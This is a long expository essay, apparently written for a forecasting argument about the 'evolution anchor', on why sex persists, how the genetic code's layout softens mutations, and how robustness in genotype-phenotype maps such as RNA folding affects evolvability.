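In most animals, a female who reproduces sexually passes on half as many of her genes per offspring as one who clones herself. Agrawal (2006), in *Evolution of Sex*, explains that when males contribute few or no resources, females supply the rest but only half of each offspring's genes. If every mother raises two young, a sexual mother has one son and one daughter on average, while an asexual mother has two daughters, who each have two more. The asexual line doubles every generation relative to the sexual one. Starting from one female in a million, it would overtake the sexual population in about 20 generations.

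This is the twofold cost of sex. It comes from producing males, so it is smaller when fathers help to raise the young, and it largely disappears in organisms such as yeast, whose mating cells are the same size. A sexual animal also has to find a mate, as Ridley notes in *The Advantage of Sex*. Melián, Alonso and colleagues (2012), in *Does Sex Speed Up Evolutionary Rate and Increase Biodiversity?*, add predators and sexually transmitted disease to the reasons why sex might slow evolution.

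Recombination also destroys good combinations. An animal that survives to breed has a set of genes that worked together at least once, and Brown University's lecture notes *Evolution of Sex* ask why breaking up that set should be an advantage. The damage depends on epistasis, the way an allele's effect varies with the other genes present. Separating alleles does little harm if they have much the same effect whatever the other genes are, but if they help only in particular combinations, recombination may break up a good combination faster than selection can spread it.

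Mating can dilute a fit individual's advantage even without epistasis. In the computer model in Holmström and Jensen's *Who runs fastest in an adaptive landscape* (2003), an unusually fit individual generally has to mate with a less fit partner, and the pair has only moderate success. For most settings, this outweighed the benefit of more varied offspring, so sex did not speed up adaptation. MacKay's model avoids the problem because both parents come from the fitter half and every pair has the same number of children. Whether sex speeds up adaptation therefore depends on how selection acts on pairs as well as on how genes combine.

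### Why sex arose and why it persists

Despite the costs, almost all complex organisms have sex at least occasionally. Every mammal and bird species is sexual, and only a few dozen species of fish, amphibians and reptiles reproduce asexually. *Why bother?*, an essay on the genetics of sex, reports that about 0.1% of the more than 300,000 species of flowering plants are asexual. Bacteria have no regular sexual cycle, but many of them exchange pieces of DNA.

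Faster adaptation can't by itself explain this pattern. Its benefit may take hundreds of generations to appear, while an asexual mutant avoids the twofold cost of sex immediately. Asexual lineages might die out sooner because they adapt poorly or accumulate harmful mutations, which would explain why they are rare. But clones could still take over sexual populations in the meantime, so most biologists look for an advantage of sex that acts more quickly.

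Recombination may have begun as a way to repair DNA. When both strands of a DNA molecule break at the same place, a cell can restore the lost sequence by using a matching molecule as a template. Cells use many of the same proteins for this repair and for crossing over, so repair is a plausible origin for the machinery. It explains less about why animals still have sex. A cell with two sets of chromosomes already has a template for repair, so an animal doesn't need a mate to provide one, and cells about to make eggs or sperm cut their own DNA to start crossing over.

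Mixing genomes also brings a more immediate benefit against parasites. A parasite that specialises in the most common type of host gives rare types an advantage, and sexual parents keep producing rare types. Because the parasite then adapts to the new types, the benefit returns every few generations. Levi Morran and colleagues found strong support for this in an experiment with nematodes and a bacterium that infects them, reported in *Running with the Red Queen* (2011). When the bacterium could evolve along with its hosts, it rapidly wiped out populations of worms that could only fertilise themselves, while populations whose worms mated with each other survived. The benefit probably varies a good deal between species, since it requires parasites that do serious harm and respond to particular host genes.

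A third group of theories concerns modifier genes, which change how often other genes recombine. According to the Brown University notes, breeders can select for more or less recombination between two chosen loci, so natural selection has such variation to act on. A modifier that increases recombination can spread by staying linked to the good combinations it helps create, but recombination soon separates it from them, so its advantage is small unless they are close together on a chromosome. Interference between loci in finite populations helps the modifier spread, because it keeps leaving good alleles stuck beside bad ones. Alexey Kondrashov's version assumes that harmful mutations together do more damage than the sum of their separate effects, so sex can remove many of them in a few deaths.

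These explanations are compatible. DNA repair could account for the machinery of recombination, parasites could keep clones from displacing sexual populations in the short run, and more efficient selection could help sexual lineages last. Faster adaptation might then be partly a by-product of a process that spread for other reasons.

In *A mixability theory for the role of sex in evolution* (2008), Adi Livnat and colleagues questioned whether breaking up good combinations is a disadvantage at all. They calculated numerically, with a standard genetic model, that sexual populations favour alleles that do well in many different combinations, even if some other allele belongs to the single best genotype. An asexual population favours the best complete genotype it has. If that is right, sex can be slower to reach the best available combination, but it tends to build genomes from alleles that work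 well with many others. The additive fitness that MacKay assumed would then be partly a product of sex, because long exposure to recombination selects for alleles whose benefits depend less on which other alleles are present.

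## The genetic code: how its layout softens mutations

The effect of a mutation inside a gene depends first on the genetic code, the table by which cells translate genes into proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 standard kinds, and the chain folds into a shape that determines what the protein can do. To make a protein, the cell copies the gene into messenger RNA, a molecule with four chemical letters (U, C, A and G). A structure called the ribosome reads the copy three letters at a time. Each group of three is a codon, and small molecules called transfer RNAs (tRNAs) bring the amino acid it specifies.

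Four letters in three positions make 64 codons. Three are stop codons, which end the protein, and the other 61 encode 20 amino acids. Leucine, serine and arginine have six codons each, while methionine and tryptophan have one each. Codons for the same amino acid mostly form blocks of two or four that differ only in the last letter.

A single-letter error can change a codon into any of nine others. The table shows all nine for CUG, one of the codons for leucine. Polar requirement is a laboratory measure of how strongly an amino acid associates with water. It runs from about 5 for the weakest association to 13 for the strongest, and leucine's value is 4.9.

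| New codon | Amino acid | Polar requirement | Squared change | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UUG, CUU, CUC, CUA | leucine | 4.9 | 0 | silent |
| AUG | methionine | 5.3 | 0.16 | mild |
| GUG | valine | 5.6 | 0.49 | mild |
| CCG | proline | 6.6 | 2.89 | often severe |
| CAG | glutamine | 8.6 | 13.69 | often severe |
| CGG | arginine | 9.1 | 17.64 | often severe |

Leucine often sits in the water-free interior of a protein, where methionine and valine also fit fairly well. Arginine usually doesn't fit there because it carries an electric charge. Proline is closer to leucine in polar requirement than arginine is, but its rigid ring can bend the chain, so one chemical property isn't enough to measure all the damage. None of these nine changes produces a stop codon, but changing the middle letter of UUG, another leucine codon, to A produces the stop codon UAG, which cuts the protein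 short.

*Evolution of the genetic code* (Novozhilov, Wolf and Koonin, 2007) reports that 69% of changes to a codon's third letter are silent, compared with 4% for the first letter and none for the second. Overall, about 24% of single-letter changes are silent. If each amino acid kept the same number of codons but they were scattered randomly across the table, only about 5% would be. Codons for the same amino acid probably form blocks because the ribosome requires a tRNA to match the first two letters closely but lets it fit the third more loosely. Many changes that aren't silent are still mild because similar amino acids have similar codons. For example, every codon with U in the middle stands for a water-avoiding amino acid.

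The same layout softens the effects of translation errors, in which the gene is intact but the ribosome accepts the wrong tRNA. *The genetic code at the balance point of error and demand* (Seo, Tlusty and Jo, 2026) gives a rate of about three misread codons in 10,000 for the bacterium *E. coli*. Bacteria miscopy about one DNA letter in a billion, or fewer, per generation. Unlike a mutation, which all the descendants inherit, a misreading spoils only one protein molecule.

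### Comparing the code with random codes

Haig and Hurst (1991), in *A quantitative measure of error minimization in the genetic code*, devised the usual test. They chose a property of amino acids, calculated how much each possible single-letter error changes it, and averaged the squares of these changes over the whole code. For CUG alone, the table above gives an average of 3.9. They then compared the natural code with random codes, made by keeping the blocks of codons in place and shuffling the 20 amino acids among them. When the property was polar requirement, only two of 10,000 random codes had a lower average than the natural code.

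Freeland and Hurst (1998), in *The Genetic Code Is One in a Million*, repeated the test with a million random codes and found 114 better ones, or about one in 8,800. When they scored errors in each codon position separately, the natural code was exceptional for the first and third, but 22% of random codes did better for the second.

In reality, however, swaps between chemically similar letters (A with G, or C with U), called transitions, happen more often than other swaps, called transversions. When Freeland and Hurst counted transitions three times as heavily, only about one random code in 20,000 beat the natural one. They then weighted errors by position too, to imitate ribosomes' mistakes. Third-letter errors counted fully, first-letter transversions and second-letter transitions counted half, and second-letter transversions counted a tenth. The natural code now scored 2.63, against an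 average of 7.63 for the random codes, and only one of the million random codes did better, with 2.61.

This is the source of the phrase "one in a million". The result is striking, but there are about 2.4 × 10^18 ways to shuffle 20 amino acids among the blocks, so one in a million would still leave more than two trillion better codes. The evidence for the weights is also weak. David Ardell, who reviewed the paper by Novozhilov and colleagues, pointed out that much of it came from experiments with one codon, UUU, and that two of the main sources disagreed about errors in the first letter. Freeland and Hurst had themselves warned that the data were limited.

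Other ways of scoring the codes make the natural code look more or less exceptional. Gilis and colleagues (2001) measured how each substitution would affect a protein's stability, gave more weight to common amino acids, and estimated that only about two random codes in a billion were better than the natural one. Rozhoňová, Martí-Gómez and colleagues (2024), in *Robust genetic codes enhance protein evolvability*, sorted amino acids into seven chemical groups and counted how many mutations stay within a group. The share was 38.5% for the natural code and 33.6% for the median random code, and about one random code in 18 did at least as well as the natural one.

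The code is better than most shuffled codes on every one of these measures, but how much better depends heavily on the measure. Because the shuffled codes keep the natural blocks, these tests leave out the contribution of the blocks, which account for all the silent mutations.

### How close the code is to an optimum

A code can be much better than average and still be easy to improve. Novozhilov and colleagues tested this with a program that repeatedly swapped the amino acids of two codon blocks, always choosing the swap that most reduced the harm from errors, until no swap helped. They ran it on the natural code and on 300 random codes, using two measures of harm.

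The natural code needed 9 swaps to reach its local optimum by one measure and 11 by the other, compared with 19 and 17 for an average random code. Novozhilov and colleagues conclude that the natural code is about halfway along a path from a random code to a nearby peak. That peak is not especially high, since 40 to 50% of the random codes ended up better than the natural code after the same optimization.

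"Halfway" refers to the number of swaps. The early swaps reduce error cost the most, and the natural code already has 80 to 91% of the improvement available between an average random code and its own peak. One obvious remaining flaw is the position of arginine, whose codons are one letter away from those of very different amino acids such as tryptophan and cysteine.

Swapping whole blocks would alter nearly every protein in a cell at once, and Novozhilov and colleagues agree that their model is a toy model. Seo and colleagues considered a smaller step, the reassignment of one codon, which gives the natural code 1,159 neighbours. If the harm from an error is proportional to the change in polar requirement, none of these neighbours is better when third-letter transitions are given a weight above 4.2, and they consider weights of about 5 to 8 realistic. If the harm is proportional to the square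 of the change, the weight has to exceed 214, which is implausible. They therefore prefer the first measure, but that argument assumes that the code is optimal.

They also scored codes on how well the number of codons for each amino acid matches its frequency in real proteins. A code that only minimised errors would use every codon for the same amino acid, which would make errors harmless but useful proteins impossible. They found the natural code close to the best available compromise between minimising errors and matching these frequencies. But the number of codons may have shaped the frequencies, rather than the reverse. Rozhoňová and colleagues cite Jack King's 1973 suggestion that some amino acids are common in proteins because they have many codons, which makes mutations more likely to produce them.

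### Whether error tolerance helps adaptation

A code that limits the damage from mutations could in principle also limit useful variation. But Ronald Fisher argued that a small random change is more likely than a large one to improve something that already works. If so, a code that makes most changes small should raise the share of mutations that help. Such a code still restricts which amino acids a single mutation can produce. *Refactoring the Genetic Code for Increased Evolvability* calculates that a single-letter change can turn an amino acid into only about six alternatives on average, counting the stop signal. The rest require two or three changes in the same codon.

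Experiments on individual genes support Fisher's side. Rozhoňová and colleagues cite studies of the antibiotic-resistance gene TEM-1 and of two genes for proteins that block an influenza protein. In these genes, amino-acid changes available through one mutation were more often beneficial than those that needed several. The code therefore made useful changes easier to reach, at least for the first step.

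Longer paths depend on the shape of the fitness landscape, which the code affects by determining which proteins are neighbours. In some yeasts CUG stands for serine instead of leucine, and Rozhoňová and colleagues give a simple example in which that one difference puts a valley between two good sequences. To test the effect more broadly, they used six data sets in which experimenters had measured the performance of every combination of amino acids at three or four positions in a protein. Because the data were complete, they could work out the landscape under any code, and they did so for 100,000 shuffled codes.

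More tolerant codes tended to give smoother landscapes, but the trend was weak. In the data for GB1, a bacterial protein that binds antibodies, the correlation between a code's tolerance and its number of peaks was −0.144, so tolerance accounted for only about 2% of the variation. The natural code produced 115 peaks for GB1, compared with a median of 231 for the shuffled codes, and fewer than one code in 2,000 produced as few. But it ranked near the middle for some of the other proteins, and for one of them, more than half of the shuffled codes gave fewer peaks.

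Rozhoňová and colleagues then simulated populations that always moved to the fittest neighbouring sequence until they reached a peak. In five of the six data sets, the natural code led to higher average final fitness than 85% of the shuffled codes. But greater tolerance was correlated with higher final fitness in only three data sets, and with slightly lower fitness in two. Populations also took slightly more steps to reach a peak under the most tolerant codes (5.3) than under the least tolerant (4.9).

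The natural code seems to help adaptation modestly. Compared with a typical shuffled code, it keeps about five more mutations in every hundred within the same chemical group. Even grouping synonymous codons into blocks reduces the share of mutations that alter a protein only from about 95% to 76%. Small advantages could add up over a long search, especially if a worse code left populations stuck on low peaks, but landscapes of three or four positions are too small to show how much. Nothing in these results suggests that the code shortens the search by several orders of magnitude, as cumulative selection does compared with blind random search.

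### How the layout arose

The most direct explanation of the layout is selection for error tolerance. Early cells probably translated their genes very inaccurately, so a code that made misreadings less harmful would have helped them immediately, whether or not it also helped later adaptation. The code's fit with the apparent pattern of ribosome errors supports this idea. Freeland and Hurst also found that the one code that outperformed the natural code on misreading performed much like it on mutation, while the code that did best on mutation was far worse on misreading. They suggest that misreading was the main pressure and that protection against mutation was a side effect, but this inference rests on only two codes and on the disputed weights.

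Another possibility is that amino acids were chemically attracted to their own codons, or to the matching part of the tRNA. Similar amino acids would then have ended up with similar codons without any selection among codes. According to Ardell's review, arginine is the only amino acid with strong evidence for such an attraction, and its placement reduces the code's error tolerance more than that of any other amino acid. Seo and colleagues note that tRNAs still work after researchers change the part that pairs with the codon, and that the measured attractions are weak and unspecific. Chemistry may have influenced the first few assignments, but it probably didn't determine the whole code.

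The coevolution theory, which Jeffrey Wong proposed in 1975, links the code's layout to the way cells make amino acids. Early life may have had only a few amino acids, and as cells evolved ways to convert these into new ones, each new amino acid took over some of its parent's codons. There is good evidence for such a link, because amino acids from the same chemical pathway tend to have codons with the same first letter, such as U in one family and A in another. But the theory doesn't explain the code's error tolerance very well. If amino acids whose codons share a first letter resemble each other, changes to the second letter should be unusually mild, because they leave the first unchanged. Freeland and Hurst found them hardly milder than in a random code.

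Francis Crick's frozen accident theory, from 1968, mainly explains why the code stopped changing. Once a cell has thousands of proteins, giving a codon a new meaning changes every protein whose gene uses it, which would almost always be fatal. The known exceptions fit this theory well. Seo and colleagues note that most natural variants give a new meaning to a stop codon, which leaves existing proteins nearly intact. *Mycoplasma* bacteria, for example, read the stop codon UGA as tryptophan. The yeasts that read CUG as serine are a rarer case, and the codon seems to have had both meanings for a long period. Freezing would also explain why the code is only partly optimised. Novozhilov and colleagues suggest that selection was still improving the code until changing it became too harmful.

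Theories of neutral emergence, which hold that error tolerance arose as a by-product, are the main challenge to the view that it was selected for. In *Genetic Code Evolution Reveals the Neutral Emergence of Mutational Robustness*, Massey (2015) simulated a code that grew as cells duplicated the genes for tRNAs and for the enzymes that load amino acids onto them. A duplicated enzyme is likely to accept an amino acid similar to the old one, and a duplicated tRNA is likely to read a similar codon. Some of the resulting codes were more error-tolerant than the natural code, although the simulation did not select for tolerance.

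Higgs reached a related conclusion in *A four-column theory for the origin of the genetic code*, using a model that includes selection. A new amino acid could join the code only if it didn't disrupt existing proteins too much, so it tended to take codons from a similar amino acid. The predicted path was about the same even without translation errors.

These models considerably weaken the statistical argument, because Haig and Hurst and their successors showed only that the code is unlikely to be a random shuffle, and neither Massey's process nor Higgs's assigns amino acids at random. Both models still depend on assumptions about the order in which amino acids arrived and how enzymes acquired new ones, which are hard to check after more than three billion years. A mixture of causes seems most likely, in which the code grew by adding similar amino acids, perhaps with some further selection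 for tolerance, and then froze.

### Recoded organisms

Engineers have since shown that the code can change in a living cell. In 2019, Jason Chin's group in Cambridge built Syn61, a strain of *E. coli* that uses only 61 of the 64 codons. In 2025 the group went further with Syn57, which omits four of the six serine codons, two of the four alanine codons and one stop codon. *Syn57 represents a new chapter in the genetic code of life*, from the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology, describes how the researchers replaced more than 101,000 codons with others of the same meaning, built the four-million-letter genome in 38 pieces and joined these in stages. Some regions resisted the changes or slowed growth, and the team had to redesign them. ZME Science reported that the finished strain grows more slowly than ordinary *E. coli*.

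The list of amino acids can change too. Mat, Xue and Wong (2010), in *Genetic Code Mutations*, studied strains of the bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* that grow on a fluorine-containing substitute for tryptophan. One line no longer needed ordinary tryptophan. Their results suggest that a fairly small number of sensitive proteins block such a change.

Syn57 makes the same proteins as before, so it doesn't yet test a different layout, but its unused codons could be reassigned. Rozhoňová and colleagues simulated such reassignments using an earlier 57-codon design, which frees a different set of seven codons. Those codons form four groups, which can be reassigned in 194,481 ways. Twenty of the resulting codes ranked in the top quarter for adaptation in all six protein data sets, and the natural code was not among them.

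Better codes may therefore be only a few reassignments away, but the existing genome is the obstacle. An engineer can replace 101,000 codons with synonyms to prepare for a later change, whereas natural selection can't favour those replacements for their future benefit, and most of them bring no immediate one.

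## Genotype-phenotype maps: why many mutations are harmless and some are useful

A silent codon change is the simplest kind of mutation that doesn't affect the phenotype. Many other mutations are harmless too, because a protein can often fold into the same shape after one amino acid is replaced by another. These mutations bring no benefit when they happen, but they can change the effects of later mutations. In a population that has accumulated them by chance, a new mutation may produce a phenotype that it couldn't have produced before.

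The idea began as an answer to the plant physiologist Frank Salisbury, who pointed out in 1969 that the possible amino-acid sequences vastly outnumber all the proteins that have ever existed on Earth, and concluded that mutation had almost no chance of producing a useful one. *From genotypes to organisms* (Manrubia, Cuesta and colleagues, 2020) describes John Maynard Smith's reply that working proteins form connected networks, so evolution can move from one to another by single mutations without passing through useless sequences. Maynard Smith compared this to a word game that turns WORD into GENE through WORE, GORE and GONE, where every step is a real word.

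Genotypes with the same phenotype form a neutral network if single mutations connect them. Mutational robustness is the share of mutations that leave the phenotype unchanged.

### RNA shapes and their networks

RNA is the best-studied example because computers can predict its folding quickly. An RNA molecule is a single strand whose letters can pair with each other, G with C, A with U and, more weakly, G with U. The strand folds back on itself to form these pairs, creating stems of paired letters and loops of unpaired ones. The sequence is the genotype, and the pattern of pairs, or shape, is the phenotype. Most studies assign each sequence only its lowest-energy shape, although a real molecule can take several (García-Galindo, Ahnert and Martin, 2023, *The non-deterministic genotype–phenotype map of RNA secondary structure*).

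Sequences far outnumber shapes. According to *The organization of biological sequences into constrained and unconstrained parts*, the 17 million possible sequences of 12 letters fold into just 57 shapes. At 20 letters there are 1.1 trillion sequences and 11,218 shapes, or nearly 100 million sequences per shape on average. The sequences are spread very unevenly, with 95% of the 20-letter sequences folding into 10% of the shapes. For almost any two shapes, some sequence that folds into one is only a few mutations away from a sequence that folds into the other.

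A small example shows how a neutral network works. In the sequence GGGGAAAACCCC, the four Gs can pair with the four Cs, the first letter with the last, the second with the second-last and so on. The pairs form a stem, the four As form a loop at its end, and the whole shape is called a hairpin. Suppose that a loop needs at least three letters and that a molecule always takes the shape with the most pairs, or this hairpin if it ties for the most. Each of the 12 letters can change into three others, so the sequence has 36 neighbours.

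| Letter that mutates | Possible changes | Changes that keep the hairpin |
|---|---|---|
| An A in the loop | 12 | 12 |
| A G in the stem | 12 | 0 |
| A C in the stem | 12 | 4 |
| Total | 36 | 16 |

Every change in the loop is harmless because the letters there don't pair. In the stem, only a change from C to U is harmless, because G can also pair with U. In total, 16 of the 36 possible changes are harmless, so the sequence has a robustness of 44%.

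About 2% of all 12-letter sequences form this hairpin. Each of the four pairs can be any of six combinations (GC, CG, AU, UA, GU or UG), and each of the four loop letters can be any of four, which gives 6^4 × 4^4 = 331,776 sequences. Single mutations can change a GC pair to GU and then AU, but they can't change it to CG without breaking the pair on the way. Each pair therefore stays in one of two groups (GC, GU and AU, or CG, UG and UA), so the sequences form 16 separate networks of 20,736 each.

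Now suppose the first A in the loop changes to G, giving GGGGGAAACCCC. The hairpin stays the same. If the first letter then changes from G to A, the original hairpin loses a pair, but the four remaining Gs can pair with the four Cs in a new hairpin, shifted along by one letter. In the starting sequence, the same change to the first letter would leave only three pairs, and no single mutation would produce the shifted hairpin. The harmless mutation in the loop allowed one further mutation to produce the new shape, which is an example of epistasis.

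### Robustness of a sequence and robustness of a shape

Robustness can both hinder and help evolvability. If nine mutations in ten change nothing, selection can act only on the tenth. But harmless mutations also let a population spread through the network of genotypes that share its phenotype, which brings new phenotypes within reach of a single mutation.

Andreas Wagner (2007), in *Robustness and evolvability*, resolved the conflict by separating the robustness of a sequence from the robustness of a shape, which is the average over all the sequences that fold into it. In the hairpin example, GGGGAAAACCCC has 16 harmless neighbours and GGGGAAAAUUUU has 20, while the average for the shape is about 17.3 out of 36, or 48%. (Real GU pairs are weak, so the second sequence would be less robust than the simple rule implies.)

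Wagner used a folding program to study sequences of 30 letters, which have 90 neighbours each. Among 75,000 single sequences, the more robust ones had fewer different shapes among their neighbours (correlation −0.64). But among 25,000 shapes, the more robust ones had more new shapes around their networks (correlation 0.55).

Both can be true because robust shapes have much larger networks. The number of sequences per shape varied by a factor of 1,600 in Wagner's sample, while the robustness of sequences varied only by a factor of 37. A robust shape therefore loses a little variety around each sequence but has many more sequences. The neighbourhoods of these sequences also overlap surprisingly little. Wagner sampled 100 sequences for each shape, and their neighbourhoods typically contained 60% as many different shapes as they would have with no overlap, compared with 1% if all the neighbourhoods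 had been identical. *A tractable genotype–phenotype map modelling the self-assembly of protein quaternary structure* offers a geometric explanation, in which a larger network spreads further through genotype space and has more surface.

The correlation of 0.55 is weaker evidence than it looks. Wagner couldn't search whole networks, so he multiplied the number of new shapes in each sample by how common the original shape was. Common shapes are more robust, so this product would tend to rise with robustness anyway.

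His simulations of populations avoid that problem. Each started with 500 identical sequences. Every sequence mutated once per generation, and selection removed any that lost the original shape. After 10 generations, populations with a common, robust shape could reach 2,118 different shapes with one more mutation, compared with 874 for populations with a rare, less robust shape. The robust populations had lost fewer members to harmful mutations and so had become more diverse. But the robust shape was about 1,000 times as common as the other and gave access to only 2.4 times as many new shapes.

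Having more shapes within reach doesn't necessarily make it easier to find a particular one. Wagner also ran random walks from one shape towards a chosen target, accepting any mutation that did not move the molecule further from it. The robustness of the starting sequence made almost no difference to how long this took, because a typical walk passed through 63 shapes and the starting point soon stopped mattering. Rare targets took longer to find. Robustness should help most when molecules have to keep working along the way, as they do in a living population, but these walks didn't require that.

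### When robustness speeds adaptation

In *Mutational robustness can facilitate adaptation* (2010), Draghi, Parsons and colleagues worked out how robustness affects the time a population takes to find a new phenotype. In their model, a mutation is harmless with probability *q*, which measures robustness. Otherwise it produces one of the K phenotypes that the genotype can reach, out of P in total. A harmless mutation replaces the K phenotypes with a new random set. The environment then changes so that one of the P phenotypes becomes the best.

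An individual is ready to adapt if the best phenotype is among the K phenotypes it can reach by mutation. Ready individuals arise at a rate proportional to *q*K/P, and each then produces the best phenotype at a rate proportional to (1 − *q*)/K. Higher robustness (*q*) therefore produces more ready individuals, but each of them produces useful mutations less often.

If any genotype can mutate to any phenotype, robustness only slows adaptation, because every individual can already produce whichever phenotype becomes useful. Draghi and colleagues also simulated 10,000 individuals, each able to reach only 5 of 100 phenotypes by mutation, and found that a moderate level of robustness gave the fastest adaptation. When robustness is very low, almost no hidden genetic variation builds up, and when it is very high, mutations hardly ever change the phenotype.

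Whether robustness speeds or slows adaptation depends on population size and mutation rate. When either is high, some individuals are likely to be ready to adapt even if robustness is low, so extra robustness is more likely to slow adaptation. But it is also more likely to increase the number of different new phenotypes that appear each generation.

Real molecules easily meet the condition that K is smaller than P. For RNA of 40 letters, Draghi and colleagues estimated that mutations can change a typical sequence's shape to about 19 of more than 60,000 others, and that a harmless mutation replaces about 30% of those 19. When they simulated the evolution of such molecules, adaptation was again fastest at intermediate robustness.

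### Experiments on proteins and RNA

In *Protein stability promotes evolvability* (2006), Bloom, Labthavikul and colleagues tested the idea with two versions of a bacterial enzyme, cytochrome P450. The versions differed at 8 of 464 amino acids and worked about equally well, but one was more stable. Ten minutes of heating ruined half of the less stable protein at 47°C and half of the more stable one at 62°C. When the researchers gave each gene an average of 4.5 random mutations, 61% of the more stable version's mutants still folded, compared with 33% of the other's.

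They then tested whether mutants had gained or improved the ability to act on five other chemicals. In 8,160 tests of each version, the stable one produced 13 improved mutants and the less stable one produced 4. One mutation let the stable version act on naproxen, an anti-inflammatory drug, by placing a charged amino acid in a pocket that normally repels water. The mutation lowered the temperature the stable version could withstand by 8°C, and in the less stable version it left only misfolded, inactive protein. This case shows how stability makes a useful mutation possible, but the totals are too small to say precisely how much it helps.

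Hayden, Ferrada and Wagner (2011), in *Cryptic genetic variation promotes rapid evolutionary adaptation in an RNA enzyme*, studied an RNA molecule that cuts other RNA. For 10 generations, they mutated two populations of this molecule and kept the molecules that still did their normal job. By the end, more than 99% of the molecules had at least one mutation, but the populations worked as well as before. The researchers then changed one chemical bond in the target and selected for molecules that could cut the new version. They compared the two populations with a third that had not accumulated such mutations.

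After five generations, the two populations with hidden variation had adapted about eight and six times as fast as the third, which started without it. Much of the gain in one of the first two came from a combination of four mutations that more than doubled the speed of the new reaction. None of the four had given a significant benefit before the change, but many molecules already carried two or three of them. In the third population, only three of the molecules sequenced in the eighth generation had all four.

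The factors of six and eight come from the generation with the largest difference. They also leave out the 10 generations of preparation, when the mutation rate was about six times as high as in the test. An engineer would have to count that preparation as part of the search. A natural population accumulates hidden variation while living in a stable environment, so it has some ready when conditions change. Those generations still count towards the total in the evolution anchor.

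Researchers can use measured fitness landscapes to look for single mutations that tend to improve the fitness effects of later ones. *Evolvability-enhancing mutations in the fitness landscapes of an RNA and a protein* (Wagner, 2023) used two such landscapes. One covers 7,882 of the 8,000 possible amino acid combinations at three positions in an antitoxin, a protein that protects bacteria from a toxin. The other covers 4,176 variants of a yeast tRNA that differ at up to 10 positions.

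He counted a beneficial mutation as evolvability-enhancing if it raised the average fitness of the genotypes one further mutation away by more than its own benefit. Without epistasis, it would raise their fitness by exactly its own benefit, so a mutation that meets this condition also makes later ones less harmful or more helpful. Such mutations made up 0.39% of all mutations in the antitoxin and 5.7% in the tRNA. After one of them, the share of next mutations that were beneficial rose from 21% to 36% in the antitoxin and from 34% to 51% in the tRNA. The most strongly evolvability-enhancing mutations in the tRNA tended to stabilise its shape, which fits the results for P450.

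Wagner also simulated 10,000 adaptive walks on each landscape. After three steps, walks that included at least one of these mutations had gained 7% to 8% more total fitness in the antitoxin landscape and reached 7% to 8% higher fitness in the tRNA landscape. The mutations were over 300 times as common in the antitoxin landscape as in versions with shuffled fitness values, and about three times as common in the tRNA landscape. But shuffling also destroys the ordinary similarity in fitness between neighbouring genotypes, so even a fairly unremarkable landscape might contain more of these mutations than its shuffled versions. We also can't tell from a few positions how much a mutation helps across a whole molecule, let alone a whole genome.

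### The bias towards simple phenotypes

Some phenotypes have far more genotypes than others, and the common ones tend to be simple. Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022), in *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*, explain this by comparing a genome to a computer program that development runs. If a typist hits keys at random on a 50-key keyboard, the chance of typing the digits 01 five hundred times in a row is one in 10^1699. But a 21-character program can print the same digits, and the chance of typing it is about one in 5 × 10^35. Random typing is therefore much more likely to produce a long repetitive output when a computer runs the text as a program than when the text itself is the output.

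The shortest program that produces an output defines its Kolmogorov complexity. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, used this idea to estimate an upper limit on how often a random input produces an output *x*:

P(*x*) ≲ 2^(−*a*K(*x*) − *b*)

Here K(*x*) is an estimate of the output's complexity, usually based on how far a computer can compress it. The constants *a* and *b* depend on the map. If *a* is 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the limit, so ten extra bits reduce it by a factor of 1,024.

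The limit holds because a common output must have a short description. Anyone who knows the map can work through every input and list each output with its probability. A standard coding method then gives an output with probability P a label of about −log₂ P bits, so common outputs get short labels and rare ones get long labels. The label describes the output, so the shortest possible description can't be much longer. This description relies on knowing the map, but if the map's rules are simple, including them adds little.

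The exact complexity of an output can't be computed in general, so the formula uses an estimate based on compression, and whether this works has to be tested. The formula also requires a map that is nonlinear, has many more inputs than outputs, and doesn't produce much output that only looks random. Dingle and colleagues found that it worked well for RNA folding, a model of daily biological rhythms and a model of plant growth. For RNA 55 letters long, half of the sequences folded into fewer than 0.1% of the shapes. A map based on a large random matrix distributed inputs among outputs just as unevenly but didn't favour simple outputs, as expected, because the map itself was complex.

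The formula gives only an upper limit, so some simple phenotypes are rare too. Each complex phenotype is rare, but there are so many that together they may outnumber the simple ones.

Johnston and colleagues tested whether the bias affects evolution in a model where square tiles stick together, much as proteins assemble into larger complexes. They selected for shapes made of 16 tiles and gave all 13 million of these the same fitness, so selection couldn't favor one over another. Yet the 17 most symmetric shapes, about one in a million, made up roughly 30% of the results. Real protein complexes also tend to be symmetric, although symmetry might also benefit them.

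### Common phenotypes and fit ones

The phenotypes that mutations produce most often need not be the best ones for the organism, as Manrubia and colleagues note. If an organism needs a complex or rare shape, a bias towards simple ones produces many mutants that don't help.

Mutation can lead a population away from the best solution when it produces a worse one more often. Suppose a common shape with a 1% advantage appears every 10 generations, while a rare shape with a 5% advantage appears once every million generations. If the chance that a new mutation escapes accidental loss roughly equals its advantage, the common shape should become established within about 1,000 generations and the rare one only after about 20 million. The population will almost certainly adopt the worse shape first, which may make the better one harder to reach.

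Natural RNA fits this picture, but the evidence has more than one explanation. RNA molecules 30 letters long can take about three million shapes, and Johnston and colleagues found only 17,603 of them in a database of natural RNA. How often those shapes appeared in the database correlated at 0.71 with how often they appeared among random sequences. Perhaps common shapes are good enough for most jobs, and the bias towards them saved time. Or the bias may have limited what evolution could find, so that it rarely came across better alternatives.

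Johnston and colleagues also expect the bias to be weak for traits that many genes affect, where useful variation is already plentiful. We therefore can't infer from results on molecules how strongly development biases the evolution of brains, or whether that bias is helpful.

### What physics supplies and what selection could have shaped

Most of these features come from physics and chemistry. Random RNA follows the same pairing rules as natural RNA, and Wagner found large neutral networks using random sequences. *Maximum mutational robustness in genotype–phenotype maps follows a self-similar blancmange-like curve* proves an upper limit on how robust a phenotype can be, and shows that some RNA shapes and some shapes in a simple protein model reach that limit exactly, without any need for selection to arrange their sequences.

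Evolution therefore didn't have to search for these networks. Johnston and colleagues cite evidence that artificial neural networks with random settings also favour simple outputs, and that training produces particular outputs about as often as random settings do. If so, engineers who use such networks also get a bias towards simplicity without searching for it, and the bias gives evolution no special advantage over them.

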